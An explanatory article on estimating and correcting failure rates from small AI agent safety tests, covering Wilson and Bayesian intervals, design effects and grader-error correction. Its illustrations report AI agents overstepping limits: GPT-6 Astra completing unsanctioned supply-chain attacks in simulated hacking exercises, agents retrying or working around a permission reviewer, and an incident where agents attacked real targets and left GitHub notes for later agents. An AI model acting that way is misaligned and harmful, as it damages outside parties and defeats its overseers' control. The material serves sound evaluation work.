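# Correcting rough failure rates from small AI agent safety tests

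## What does a failure rate from a scripted test measure?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so that it can work through tasks of many steps with little supervision. Before a developer releases one, internal or external testers usually check whether it will take unauthorised actions, such as leaking confidential data or breaking into a computer unrelated to its task. Testers often write a set of situations in which the agent could misbehave, run it through each one several times, and count how often it misbehaves. Safety reports give the result as a percentage, called the failure rate.

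Scripted test sets are often small because someone has to write each situation, make it believable and check what happened in it. A failure rate from a small set is rough. It can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to size, such as testers choosing unusually hard situations or misjudging some outcomes. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists faced most of these problems long before AI agents existed, and many of the corrections come from their work. The right correction depends on how the testers produced the rate and what the reader wants to learn from it.

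### From scenario to rate

A scenario is a written situation, with tools and data, in which testers place an agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers cast the model as a research assistant inside a leading AI company and looked for signs that the model would sabotage AI safety research. The tools may be real programs on a sealed-off computer, or a second language model may stand in for them and write the replies that a real website or server would have given.

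A run is one attempt by the agent at one scenario. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can handle a scenario properly nine times and go wrong on the tenth. Testers therefore repeat each scenario. A grader then examines the record of every run and marks it as a failure if the agent did what the testers were trying to detect. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule ("did this file leave this folder?") or another language model. The observed rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs counted, which may exclude some runs, such as those in which the software crashed.

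A failure rate depends heavily on what the testers count as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the safety testing of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a test in which an automatic reviewer has just refused the agent permission to run a command. OpenAI counted it as a failure if the agent retried a similar command or found a way around the reviewer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Nearly all of those failures were retries, and the model exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up in only 0.3% of runs. If OpenAI had counted only these more serious cases, it would have reported a failure rate of 0.3% from the same runs. Both figures are correct, but a reader could mistake the 5% for the rate at which the agent got around its reviewer.

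### Bias and sampling error

The rate that someone wants to know is the target rate. The observed rate differs from it for two kinds of reason:

observed rate − target rate = bias + sampling error

Sampling error comes from having few runs or few scenarios, and it shrinks as testers add more. Bias pushes the estimate in one direction, and more runs of the same kind do not reduce it.

Suppose an agent fails in 10% of runs, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. In 1,000 runs, we would expect 100 failures and 900 harmless runs. The grader would flag all 100 failures and 45 of the harmless runs, or 145 in total, so the measured failure rate would be 14.5% rather than the true 10%.

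A tester who makes only 100 runs will not see exactly 14.5%, and might get 11 flags or 18 by chance. If the runs are independent, the typical distance from 14.5% (the standard deviation) is the square root of 0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 100, or about 3.5 percentage points. With 10,000 runs it falls to about 0.35 points, so the observed rate will usually be very close to 14.5%, even though the true rate is 10%.

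The typical total error from bias and sampling error together is √(bias² + standard deviation²). This is 5.7 points with 100 runs and 4.5 points with 10,000 runs, nearly all of it bias. Running the test a hundred times as often therefore removes only about a fifth of the error. The larger test may even mislead more, since readers will tend to trust a result based on 10,000 runs. Checking a modest number of the grader's decisions by hand would have helped more than the extra runs.

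### Three possible targets

The same observed failure rate can be accurate for one target and badly biased for another. People commonly have three targets in mind.

The narrowest target is how often the agent fails on the exact scenarios in the test. A wider target is its failure rate on similar scenarios, including those the testers could have written but didn't. The widest is its failure rate in real use, across whatever tasks people give it.

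The first two have established names. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance on evaluation statistics, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST had tests with right and wrong answers in mind, but the distinction applies directly to safety tests if "scenario" replaces "question" and "failure" replaces "wrong answer".

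Generalized accuracy is more uncertain than accuracy on the fixed set of questions, because those questions are themselves a sample from a larger pool. When NIST compared models on a set of difficult science questions, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models that differed clearly in accuracy on the fixed set did not differ clearly in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a tester who runs a single scenario a thousand times will have a precise failure rate for that scenario but will know almost nothing about the failure rate on another.

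How much this matters depends on where the variation lies. NIST looked at two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one, a set of word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and most of the variation was between questions. On the other, which involved judging whether arguments were valid, the questions differed less and the models were less consistent when given the same question again. Agent tests can show either pattern. If an agent nearly always fails some scenarios and nearly always passes the rest, repeating them adds little information, and the overall rate depends heavily on which scenarios the test happens to include.

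Neither of NIST's two terms covers the third target. Scenarios "similar to those in the test" may all be far harder than ordinary work. Developers often make them hard on purpose, because they rarely learn anything from easy ones. OpenAI repeatedly warns that the error rates on its hardest safety tests do not represent average production traffic, meaning ordinary user requests. Some of those tests consist of cases its earlier models handled badly.

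OpenAI came closer to the third target with a different method. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each, and used a monitoring model to flag bad behaviour. The monitor raised 34 flags at the upper severity levels, a rate of 0.063%. It raised milder flags on 13.62% of tasks, so the definition of failure matters here too. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal risk and cautions against reading it as a direct measure of safety among outside customers, whose tasks differ. A target described as "real use" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose use it is and which safeguards are switched on.

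### AISI's simulated-attack test of GPT-6 Astra

A test that AISI published in September 2026 illustrates these distinctions with a real failure rate. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked real targets outside the exercise while testers were measuring their hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses one such case at the institute itself, in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

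AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. OpenAI describes each scenario as imitating a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the instructions asked the model only to complete the exercise. Language models simulated everything else, so no action reached a real system. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

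AISI counted a failure when a model completed a supply-chain attack, which means it tampered with software outside the exercise that other people rely on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a smaller set of tests, so the three rates do not all describe the same set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* gives the same percentages without the run totals. Astra's rate excludes runs in which it began an attack but did not finish it, so the share of its runs with any attack activity is at least 29.2%.

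Constantin does report counts for one part of the work. On the 10 scenarios most likely to set off the behaviour, Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs, or 52%. AISI then told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49, or about 8%. The choice of scenarios raised the rate from 29.2% to 52%, and changing the instructions then cut it by a factor of six. Any single percentage for how often Astra does this therefore applies only to a particular set of scenarios and wording of the instructions.

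What counts as a failure is also open to dispute. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the only reply it ever got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as a yes. The set-up arguably invited that misreading, and a strict grader and a lenient one might score such runs differently. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI held that the actions were still failures to follow the evaluation's instructions. The main limitation AISI named was that the model may have acted as it did because it had noticed the simulation.

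OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI's post, gives a second pair of figures for AISI's test. In scenarios whose stated scope did not mention internet access, the count was 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0%. When AISI changed the wording to rule out the internet more explicitly, the count was 2 of 500.

The system card doesn't explain why one headline figure is 12.0% and the other 29.2%, and the cause can't be inferred from the figures alone. AISI may have used different scenarios, wording or versions of the model in the two sets of runs. The definition of failure may also have changed, since the card describes a range of malicious actions and then refers loosely to "this behavior". A changed definition would be a surprising explanation on its own, though, because a looser definition should catch more runs, and the loosely defined figure is the lower one.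 Until the gap is explained, it would be unwise to average the two figures or read them as a trend.

Of the three targets, 29.2% directly estimates only the first, the rate on AISI's own scenarios with the filters off, to the extent that the grading was right. It is weaker evidence about similar scenarios. AISI modelled the test on real incidents, which is a good reason to think that the scenarios resemble things that happen, but it did not draw them at random from all such exercises. The figure does not estimate the rate in real use, because few users ask an agent to solve a near-impossible hacking exercise, and those who do would normally meet the safeguards that AISI had removed. AISI's own statement about behaviour outside the simulation was suitably limited. Help Net Security reports that the institute considered it possible that the model could attempt the same behaviour there, but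 the statement did not give a rate.

### An invented example

Published tests seldom include all the numbers a correction needs, so the arithmetic here uses an invented test. Suppose testers write 12 scenarios for an office agent that can read files and send messages. Six put the agent under pressure, for example with a tight deadline and a permission limit that hinders the task, and six are routine. The agent runs each scenario 10 times, and the grader flags any run in which the agent seems to have leaked data or acted outside its permissions.

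| Invented data | Scenarios | Runs | Flagged runs | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 6 | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Routine | 6 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| All | 12 | 120 | 18 | 15.0% |

The testers would probably report 15%. With so few runs and scenarios, sampling error alone could move that figure by several points. Bias is a separate matter, and each source of it has a size that someone must either measure or assume. A number that describes this size, such as the share of harmless runs that the grader correctly leaves unflagged, is called a bias parameter. In the invented test, bias could enter in these ways:

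- The grader may have flagged harmless runs or missed real failures, which would make the count of 18 too high or too low.
- In some of the 120 runs the agent may never have reached the point at which it could fail, and counting those runs as successes pulls the rate down.
- Half of the scenarios involve pressure because the testers wrote them that way, so if pressure is less common in real work, 15% overstates the rate in use.
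- The agent may have recognised that it was in a test and behaved better, or in some cases worse, than it would have otherwise.
- A serious kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly not appear among 120, and the testers would be wrong to put its rate at zero.

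## How much can a few dozen runs tell us?

Testers usually show the sampling error in a failure rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the observed rate. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a new range each time, about 95% of those ranges should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is called the method's coverage. The interval does not account for bias.

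With a few dozen runs, the choice of formula for the confidence interval matters a good deal, and the most familiar one performs badly. Repeated runs of the same scenario are a bigger problem, because ten runs of one scenario usually provide less information than one run of each of ten scenarios. Testers who overlook this will get a much too narrow interval from any standard formula.

### Where the textbook interval breaks down

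The textbook interval takes the observed rate p from n runs and goes about two standard errors either way:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In the invented test, 18 of 120 runs were flagged, so the formula gives 15% plus or minus 6.4 points, or 8.6% to 21.4%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. With few runs, or a rate close to zero, the actual distribution is lopsided and the approximation is poor.

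The formula's faults are easiest to see in a single scenario. If the agent runs it 10 times without a flag, the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. With one flag in 10 runs, the interval is −8.6% to 28.6%, but a failure rate can't be negative. According to *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the interval extends below 0% whenever a nonzero observed rate is below 1 ÷ (1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of runs. With 120 runs, that happens at one to three failures.

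Both faults arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. A tester who happens to see too few failures therefore gets an estimate that is too low and a margin of error that is too small.

### The Wilson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by working out the standard error from each possible true rate. It keeps every true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives:

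(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the invented test, the interval is now 9.7% to 22.5%. It extends further above 15% than below it, because a somewhat higher true rate could easily have produced 18 flags. For the single scenario with one flag in 10 runs, the interval is 1.8% to 40.4%, so 10 runs can establish little.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test. A Beta distribution is convenient because updating it only requires addition. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the agent fails *k* times in *n* runs, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The prior acts like *a* extra failures and *b* extra successes. With the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, the invented test gives Beta(19, 103). The middle 95% of that distribution is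 again about 9.7% to 22.5%.

Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the Bayesian range. People often mistakenly read ordinary confidence intervals the same way. The Bayesian result depends on the prior, most strongly when failures are few. After 10 clean runs, the uniform prior gives an average estimate of 8.3%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½), gives 4.5%. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the results, rather than someone's expectations about the model, determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can tighten the interval but consider it hard to justify in practice.

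### When nothing fails

If the agent never fails in n runs, we can still calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate, r. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. For 0 failures in 120 runs, the rule gives a limit of 2.5%, and the exact calculation gives 2.47%.

This limit is one-sided. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. The upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval for the same data is 3.1%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Testers who compare upper limits from two reports should check whether each limit is one-sided or two-sided.

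Under the same rule, lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent runs with no failures. Few teams can run that many scripted agent tests, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate very rare failures.

### How the intervals perform in trials

Researchers can easily check coverage by simulation, because they choose the true rate and can count how often the interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and generated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations) for every rate. Even with 100 observations, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size.

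In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a wider comparison to choose the default methods for a software package called evalstats. The comparison included the bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeated samples from the observed data and measures how much their average varies. With 15 simulated pass-or-fail observations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 95.6% of the time for Wilson, 69.4% for the bootstrap and 69.1% for the textbook formula. With 100 observations, the rates were 94.6%, 91.4% and 91.3%.

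The bootstrap fails here for much the same reason as the textbook formula. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no failures in 15 runs is about 74%. Resampling a set with no failures produces only more sets with no failures, so the interval is 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. This happened often in Arawjo's simulations because seven of the 12 true rates lay within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. When he instead drew samples of 15 from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark result as the truth, the bootstrap interval contained the true value 85.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%. The simulated 69% therefore understates the bootstrap's coverage for tests in general, but it may be closer to the coverage for safety tests, where failure rates are often only a few percent.

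The evidence for Wilson over the textbook formula is strong, and switching takes no extra effort. But unlike most agent tests, these trials gave each question one answer and treated the answers as independent.

### Ten runs of one scenario

Suppose the six pressure scenarios in the invented test produced 7, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 flags out of 10 runs each, and the six routine ones produced 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. One scenario accounts for 7 of the 18 flags. Without that scenario, the testers would have reported 11 flags in 110 runs, or 10% instead of 15%. The Wilson interval of 9.7% to 22.5% doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the 120 runs were 120 separate pieces of evidence about how the agent behaves across scenarios of this kind.

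The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between scenarios. The rest comes from the agent behaving differently on repeated attempts at the same scenario. If ρ is 0, all scenarios have the same failure rate, and repeating one is as informative as running a new one. If ρ is 1, the agent always fails some scenarios and never fails the others, so running a scenario more than once adds no information. The invented counts give a ρ of about 0.3.

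With m runs per scenario, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ because each run shares its scenario with m − 1 others, and its result has correlation ρ with each of theirs. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. In the invented test, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 120 runs carry as much information as about 32.4 independent ones. Using 32.4 instead of 120 in the Wilson formula, with the rate still at 15%, widens the interval to 6.5%–30.9%.

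| ρ (invented test) | Design effect | Independent runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 120 | 9.7% to 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 32 | 6.5% to 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 22 | 5.5% to 35.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 16 | 4.7% to 38.5% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 12 | 4.0% to 43.0% |

Combining the design effect with the Wilson interval in this way is an approximation, but a rough check supports the size of the correction. If we treat the 12 scenario rates as the only data, the standard error is 6.3 points. This is almost exactly what the design effect implies, and nearly twice the 3.3 points that the textbook formula gives for 120 independent runs.

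A value of 0.3 is on the low side of what researchers have measured for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.304 to 0.774 for models with web search that made 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools. On FRAMES, where the model must combine facts from several documents, the values ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. These values describe right and wrong answers, and safety failures could behave differently.

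Testers also can't safely carry a value over from an earlier model. On the same set of the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. The newer model was more consistent, so repeating a question added less information.

Repeated grades of the same answer can also be highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined language models that rated the same answer ten times and found that treating the ten ratings as independent understated the standard error by a factor of 2.7 in the median setting. That corresponds to a design effect of about 7, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones.

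### More scenarios or more repeats?

Repeating the same scenarios soon stops helping much, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. With 12 scenarios and a ρ of 0.3, that limit is 40. Doubling the repeats in the invented test from 10 to 20 per scenario would double the total to 240 runs, but raise the equivalent number of independent runs only from 32 to 36. Keeping the total at 120 runs but spreading them over 60 scenarios, with two runs each, would raise it to 92.

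Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a formula that splits the variance into two parts. One shrinks only with more tasks, and the other shrinks with more runs, whether on new tasks or the same ones. In their example, the differences between tasks are five times as large as the variation within them, so spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%. But the confidence interval they recommend elsewhere in the article divides by the total number of runs, which leaves out the differences between tasks. The split formula is therefore better for testers who want to generalise to new tasks.

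This advice is based only on the cost of running the agent. Writing a believable scenario may take days, while another run may cost a few dollars. A team with 12 good scenarios can reasonably repeat them, but it shouldn't expect the repeats to make up for the scenarios it didn't write.

Repeats are also more useful when the goal is to estimate the failure rate on the fixed set of scenarios. If one run cannot affect another, sampling error then comes only from the agent's inconsistency, and the standard error in the invented test falls to about 2.7 points. The ordinary 120-run interval is slightly too wide for this failure rate and much too narrow for the rate across similar scenarios.

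Testers who run each task only once can't tell how much the results would vary if they repeated it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves this by comparing two kinds of task set that look identical after one run of each task. In the first, every repeat of a task would give the same result, so the observed rate is exact. In the second, about half the repeats of each task would give the opposite result. An interval that is valid for both must be wide, even when the observed rate is exact. A second run of each task starts to show which case applies.

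A small test can still detect a large difference. In AISI's simulated-attack test, plainer instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's completed attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If ρ was 0.3 and AISI spread the runs evenly over the 10 scenarios, the intervals are about 33% to 71% before the change and 2% to 26% after it. The intervals are wide, but they don't overlap. About 50 runs with each wording were enough to show that the wording mattered on those scenarios, but far too few to tell whether the plainer wording leaves a rate of 3% or 20%.

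### Mixed models, and what 12 scenarios allow

The design effect squeezes the differences between scenarios into one number. A mixed model estimates those differences directly. In its simplest form, it gives scenario i a failure probability rᵢ and describes it as:

log(rᵢ ÷ (1 − rᵢ)) = α + bᵢ

Here α is the level for a typical scenario, and bᵢ is how much harder or easier scenario i is. The model treats the bᵢ as draws from a bell curve and estimates their spread. Within a scenario, each run is a weighted coin toss with probability rᵢ. The logarithm keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

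Other fields have long used these models for grouped data. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an example from defence testing, where a system may perform better on some days than on others. A mixed model can account for these differences and still support conclusions about days without trials. In an agent test, the runs are grouped by scenario instead of by day.

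In NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 22 language models on three large benchmarks. They found that when the statistical model suits the data, it gives correct estimates of accuracy on similar questions, with less uncertainty than simple averaging. The uncertainty is lower because the method makes extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, and the data can help check some of them.

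Estimates for individual questions can also help check difficulty labels. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Safety testers who sort their scenarios into "pressure" and "routine" could be wrong in the same way. In the invented test, two of the six pressure scenarios produced no flags at all, while one routine scenario produced three.

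Twelve scenarios and one agent provide much less data than 22 models on a large benchmark. The model has to estimate the spread between scenarios from 12 values, and six of the invented scenarios have no flags, which could happen with a true rate of 0.1% or of 10%. That is too little data to check the bell curve. By a standard approximation, ρ has a standard error of about 0.12, so values from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 would all fit. Even unlimited repeats would reduce that error only to about 0.09, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 0.03 or less.

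Specialists have mostly avoided promising much from so few runs. Arawjo's package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and he leaves validating its intervals for repeated runs to later work. He also notes that the NIST researchers themselves think very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method, meaning one that doesn't use a prior.

A Bayesian interval is probably the best option. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that came in groups, with a different success rate for each group, and compared several intervals. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. The textbook interval's coverage was too low on small sets, even after the usual correction for grouping. However, they simulated the data from the same kind of model they then fitted, which is the most favourable case. With 12 scenarios, the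 prior on the spread between groups will also noticeably affect the width of the interval, so it is worth trying more than one prior.

The α in a mixed model describes the typical scenario, where the failure rate can be far below the average over all scenarios. In the invented test, the median scenario has a failure rate of 5%, but the average is 15% because a few scenarios produce most of the failures. Converting α into a percentage and reporting it as the overall failure rate will therefore understate that rate. Averaging the model's probabilities over the whole range of scenarios gives the correct estimate.

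### Pooling different models

Combining runs from different models creates a similar problem, and the July 2026 hacking incident at AISI shows how misleading the combined rate can be. AISI had run a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs (8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%).

Of the 19 separate actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

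| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% (rule of three) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% is well below the observed rate for Mythos 5 and well above the rate for every other model. It mostly reflects how AISI divided the runs among the models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and the model had behaved the same way, about 26 runs would have contained unsanctioned actions.

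Even the separate rows are less certain than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the software-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs also covered two simulated networks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended scope. The interval of 11.4% to 35.2% for Mythos 5 is therefore too narrow, but we can't tell from the counts alone by how much.

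## How are the grader's mistakes taken out of the rate?

The intervals so far are calculated as if every flagged run were a real failure and every unflagged run were harmless. If testers know how often the grader flags harmless runs and how often it misses real failures, they can use the share of runs it flagged to estimate the share that really failed.

To describe the grader's mistakes, testers measure its sensitivity, the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless runs it leaves unflagged. They use a calibration set, which is a group of runs that both the grader and trusted humans have labelled.

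### From flags back to failures

Write r for the true failure rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The grader flags a share Se of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the harmless runs. Together these make up the observed rate:

observed rate = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

observed rate = (1 − Sp) + r × (Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

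corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags an agent would get even if it never failed. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the grader flags failures minus the rate at which it flags harmless runs. When J is zero, the grader flags both equally often, so its flags carry no information.

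Suppose the grader in the invented test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The observed 15% becomes (0.15 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 13.3%, which is 16 of the 120 runs. This matches the 18 flags the testers saw, because the grader should flag, on average, 12.8 of the 16 failures and 5.2 of the 104 harmless runs.

The correction is small because the 3.2 missed failures offset most of the 5.2 false alarms. With this grader, the two would cancel exactly at a true rate of 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for this point, (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp). The observed rate is too high on average when the true rate is below this point, and too low when it is above. Cancellation can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models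 that recommend items missing from the catalogue, the grader made 8 false alarms and missed 16 cases, but the rate shifted by only 4 points.

### Why false alarms matter most

When failures are rare, nearly all runs are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. With the invented grader, false alarms make up most of the flags once the true rate falls to 5%:

| True rate (invented grader) | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
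|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 13.3% | 15.0% | 29% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 54% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

For the same reason, the corrected rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the invented test, changing the specificity by one point moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while changing the sensitivity by one point moves it by about 0.2. If the specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be zero, because a grader that wrongly flags 15% of harmless runs would produce 18 flags in 120 runs even if the agent never failed.

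At a specificity of 0.80, the formula gives −8.3%. A negative result means the grader flagged fewer runs than its measured false-alarm rate would predict if every run were harmless. This can happen by chance, especially with few runs or few labels. It can also mean that the grader raises false alarms less often on the test than on the calibration set.

Analysts usually replace negative corrected rates with zero. This gives a possible rate, but it raises the average of many corrected rates because it removes errors that push a rate below zero and keeps errors that push rates up. Readers may also mistake the zero for a clean result when the data may be consistent with a failure rate of several percent. Negative results arise easily when labels are scarce. For the recommender study's film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below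 zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

A grader that misses most failures makes the flagged rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model grader for agents that carry out transactions in live use. On one batch the grader flagged nothing, so no formula could recover any failures it missed. For batches with some flags, the study estimated that a flagged rate of 10% implies a true rate of 29% to 56%. This estimate is meant only as an order of magnitude, because the sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of defect types the grader caught, while the correction needs the share of faulty conversation turns it caught.

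### Building a calibration set

Sensitivity is hard to measure because a random sample of runs contains few true failures. If the testers label 30 of the 120 invented runs, they should expect to find about four true failures. If the grader caught three of those four, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 30% to 95%. At a true failure rate of 1%, testers would have to label about 2,000 runs to find 20 failures.

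Testers need to label some unflagged runs as well as the flagged ones, because every failure the grader missed is among the unflagged runs. Suppose 13 of the 18 flagged runs are real failures and the other 102 runs contain three more. The grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, is then 13 out of 16, or 81%. Testers who read all the flagged runs and a random third of the rest would expect to find one of the three missed failures. If they divided 13 by 14, they would overestimate the sensitivity at 93%. Counting each labelled run from the unflagged group three times removes this bias, but the estimate still depends heavily on how many of the three they happen to find.

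Testers can also add failures to the calibration set, for example from earlier tests. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as the grader flags failures at the same rate in both, and harmless runs at the same rate in both. But added failures are probably more blatant than natural ones, which would make the grader's sensitivity look too high.

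False alarms are easier to measure if some cases are known to be harmless. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated how many scientific papers were written by language models. It measured its detector's false-alarm rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, before these models were in use, and assumed that the detector missed nothing. If a grader misses failures, that assumption makes the corrected rate too low. In the invented test, it would give 10.5% instead of 13.3%.

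Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels. The best ratio of harmless runs to failures is roughly (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)), where p is the observed rate. For the invented test, this is about 2.8 to 1. Testers don't know the grader's error rates beforehand, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of, say, 10 labels of each kind.

The people who label the runs should not see the grader's verdict first, since it may influence their labels and make the grader look more accurate than it is. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict. The researchers later relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and got the same label for 94.9% of them. They don't treat this as a measure of the verdict's effect, because they had also changed some of the entries on the form.

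### Carrying the grader's uncertainty into the interval

If the testers knew the grader's error rates exactly, they could correct both ends of the ordinary interval. For the invented test, the Wilson interval of 9.7% to 22.5% would become 6.3% to 23.3%. In practice the error rates are estimates too, so the interval has to be wider.

Lee and colleagues use a formula in which the variance of the corrected rate has three parts:

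[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and failed runs in the calibration set. The first part comes from the test itself, the second from uncertainty about specificity and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. All three are divided by J squared, so they are larger when the grader is weak.

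Suppose the testers labelled 100 separate runs, and the grader flagged 16 of 20 failures and left 76 of 80 harmless runs unflagged. Specificity then contributes about 27% of the variance and sensitivity about 9%, even though sensitivity is estimated from only 20 runs and specificity from 80. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary observations to each count to improve the interval in small samples. With that adjustment, the interval for the invented test is 2.9% to 26.0%.

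This calculation still treats the 120 runs as independent. If we use the 32 independent runs that the design effect implies, the interval becomes 0% to 38%. That interval is rough, because the formula was not built for repeated scenarios and the grader's mistakes may also cluster by scenario. But it better reflects what the invented test shows about similar scenarios than "13.3%" alone.

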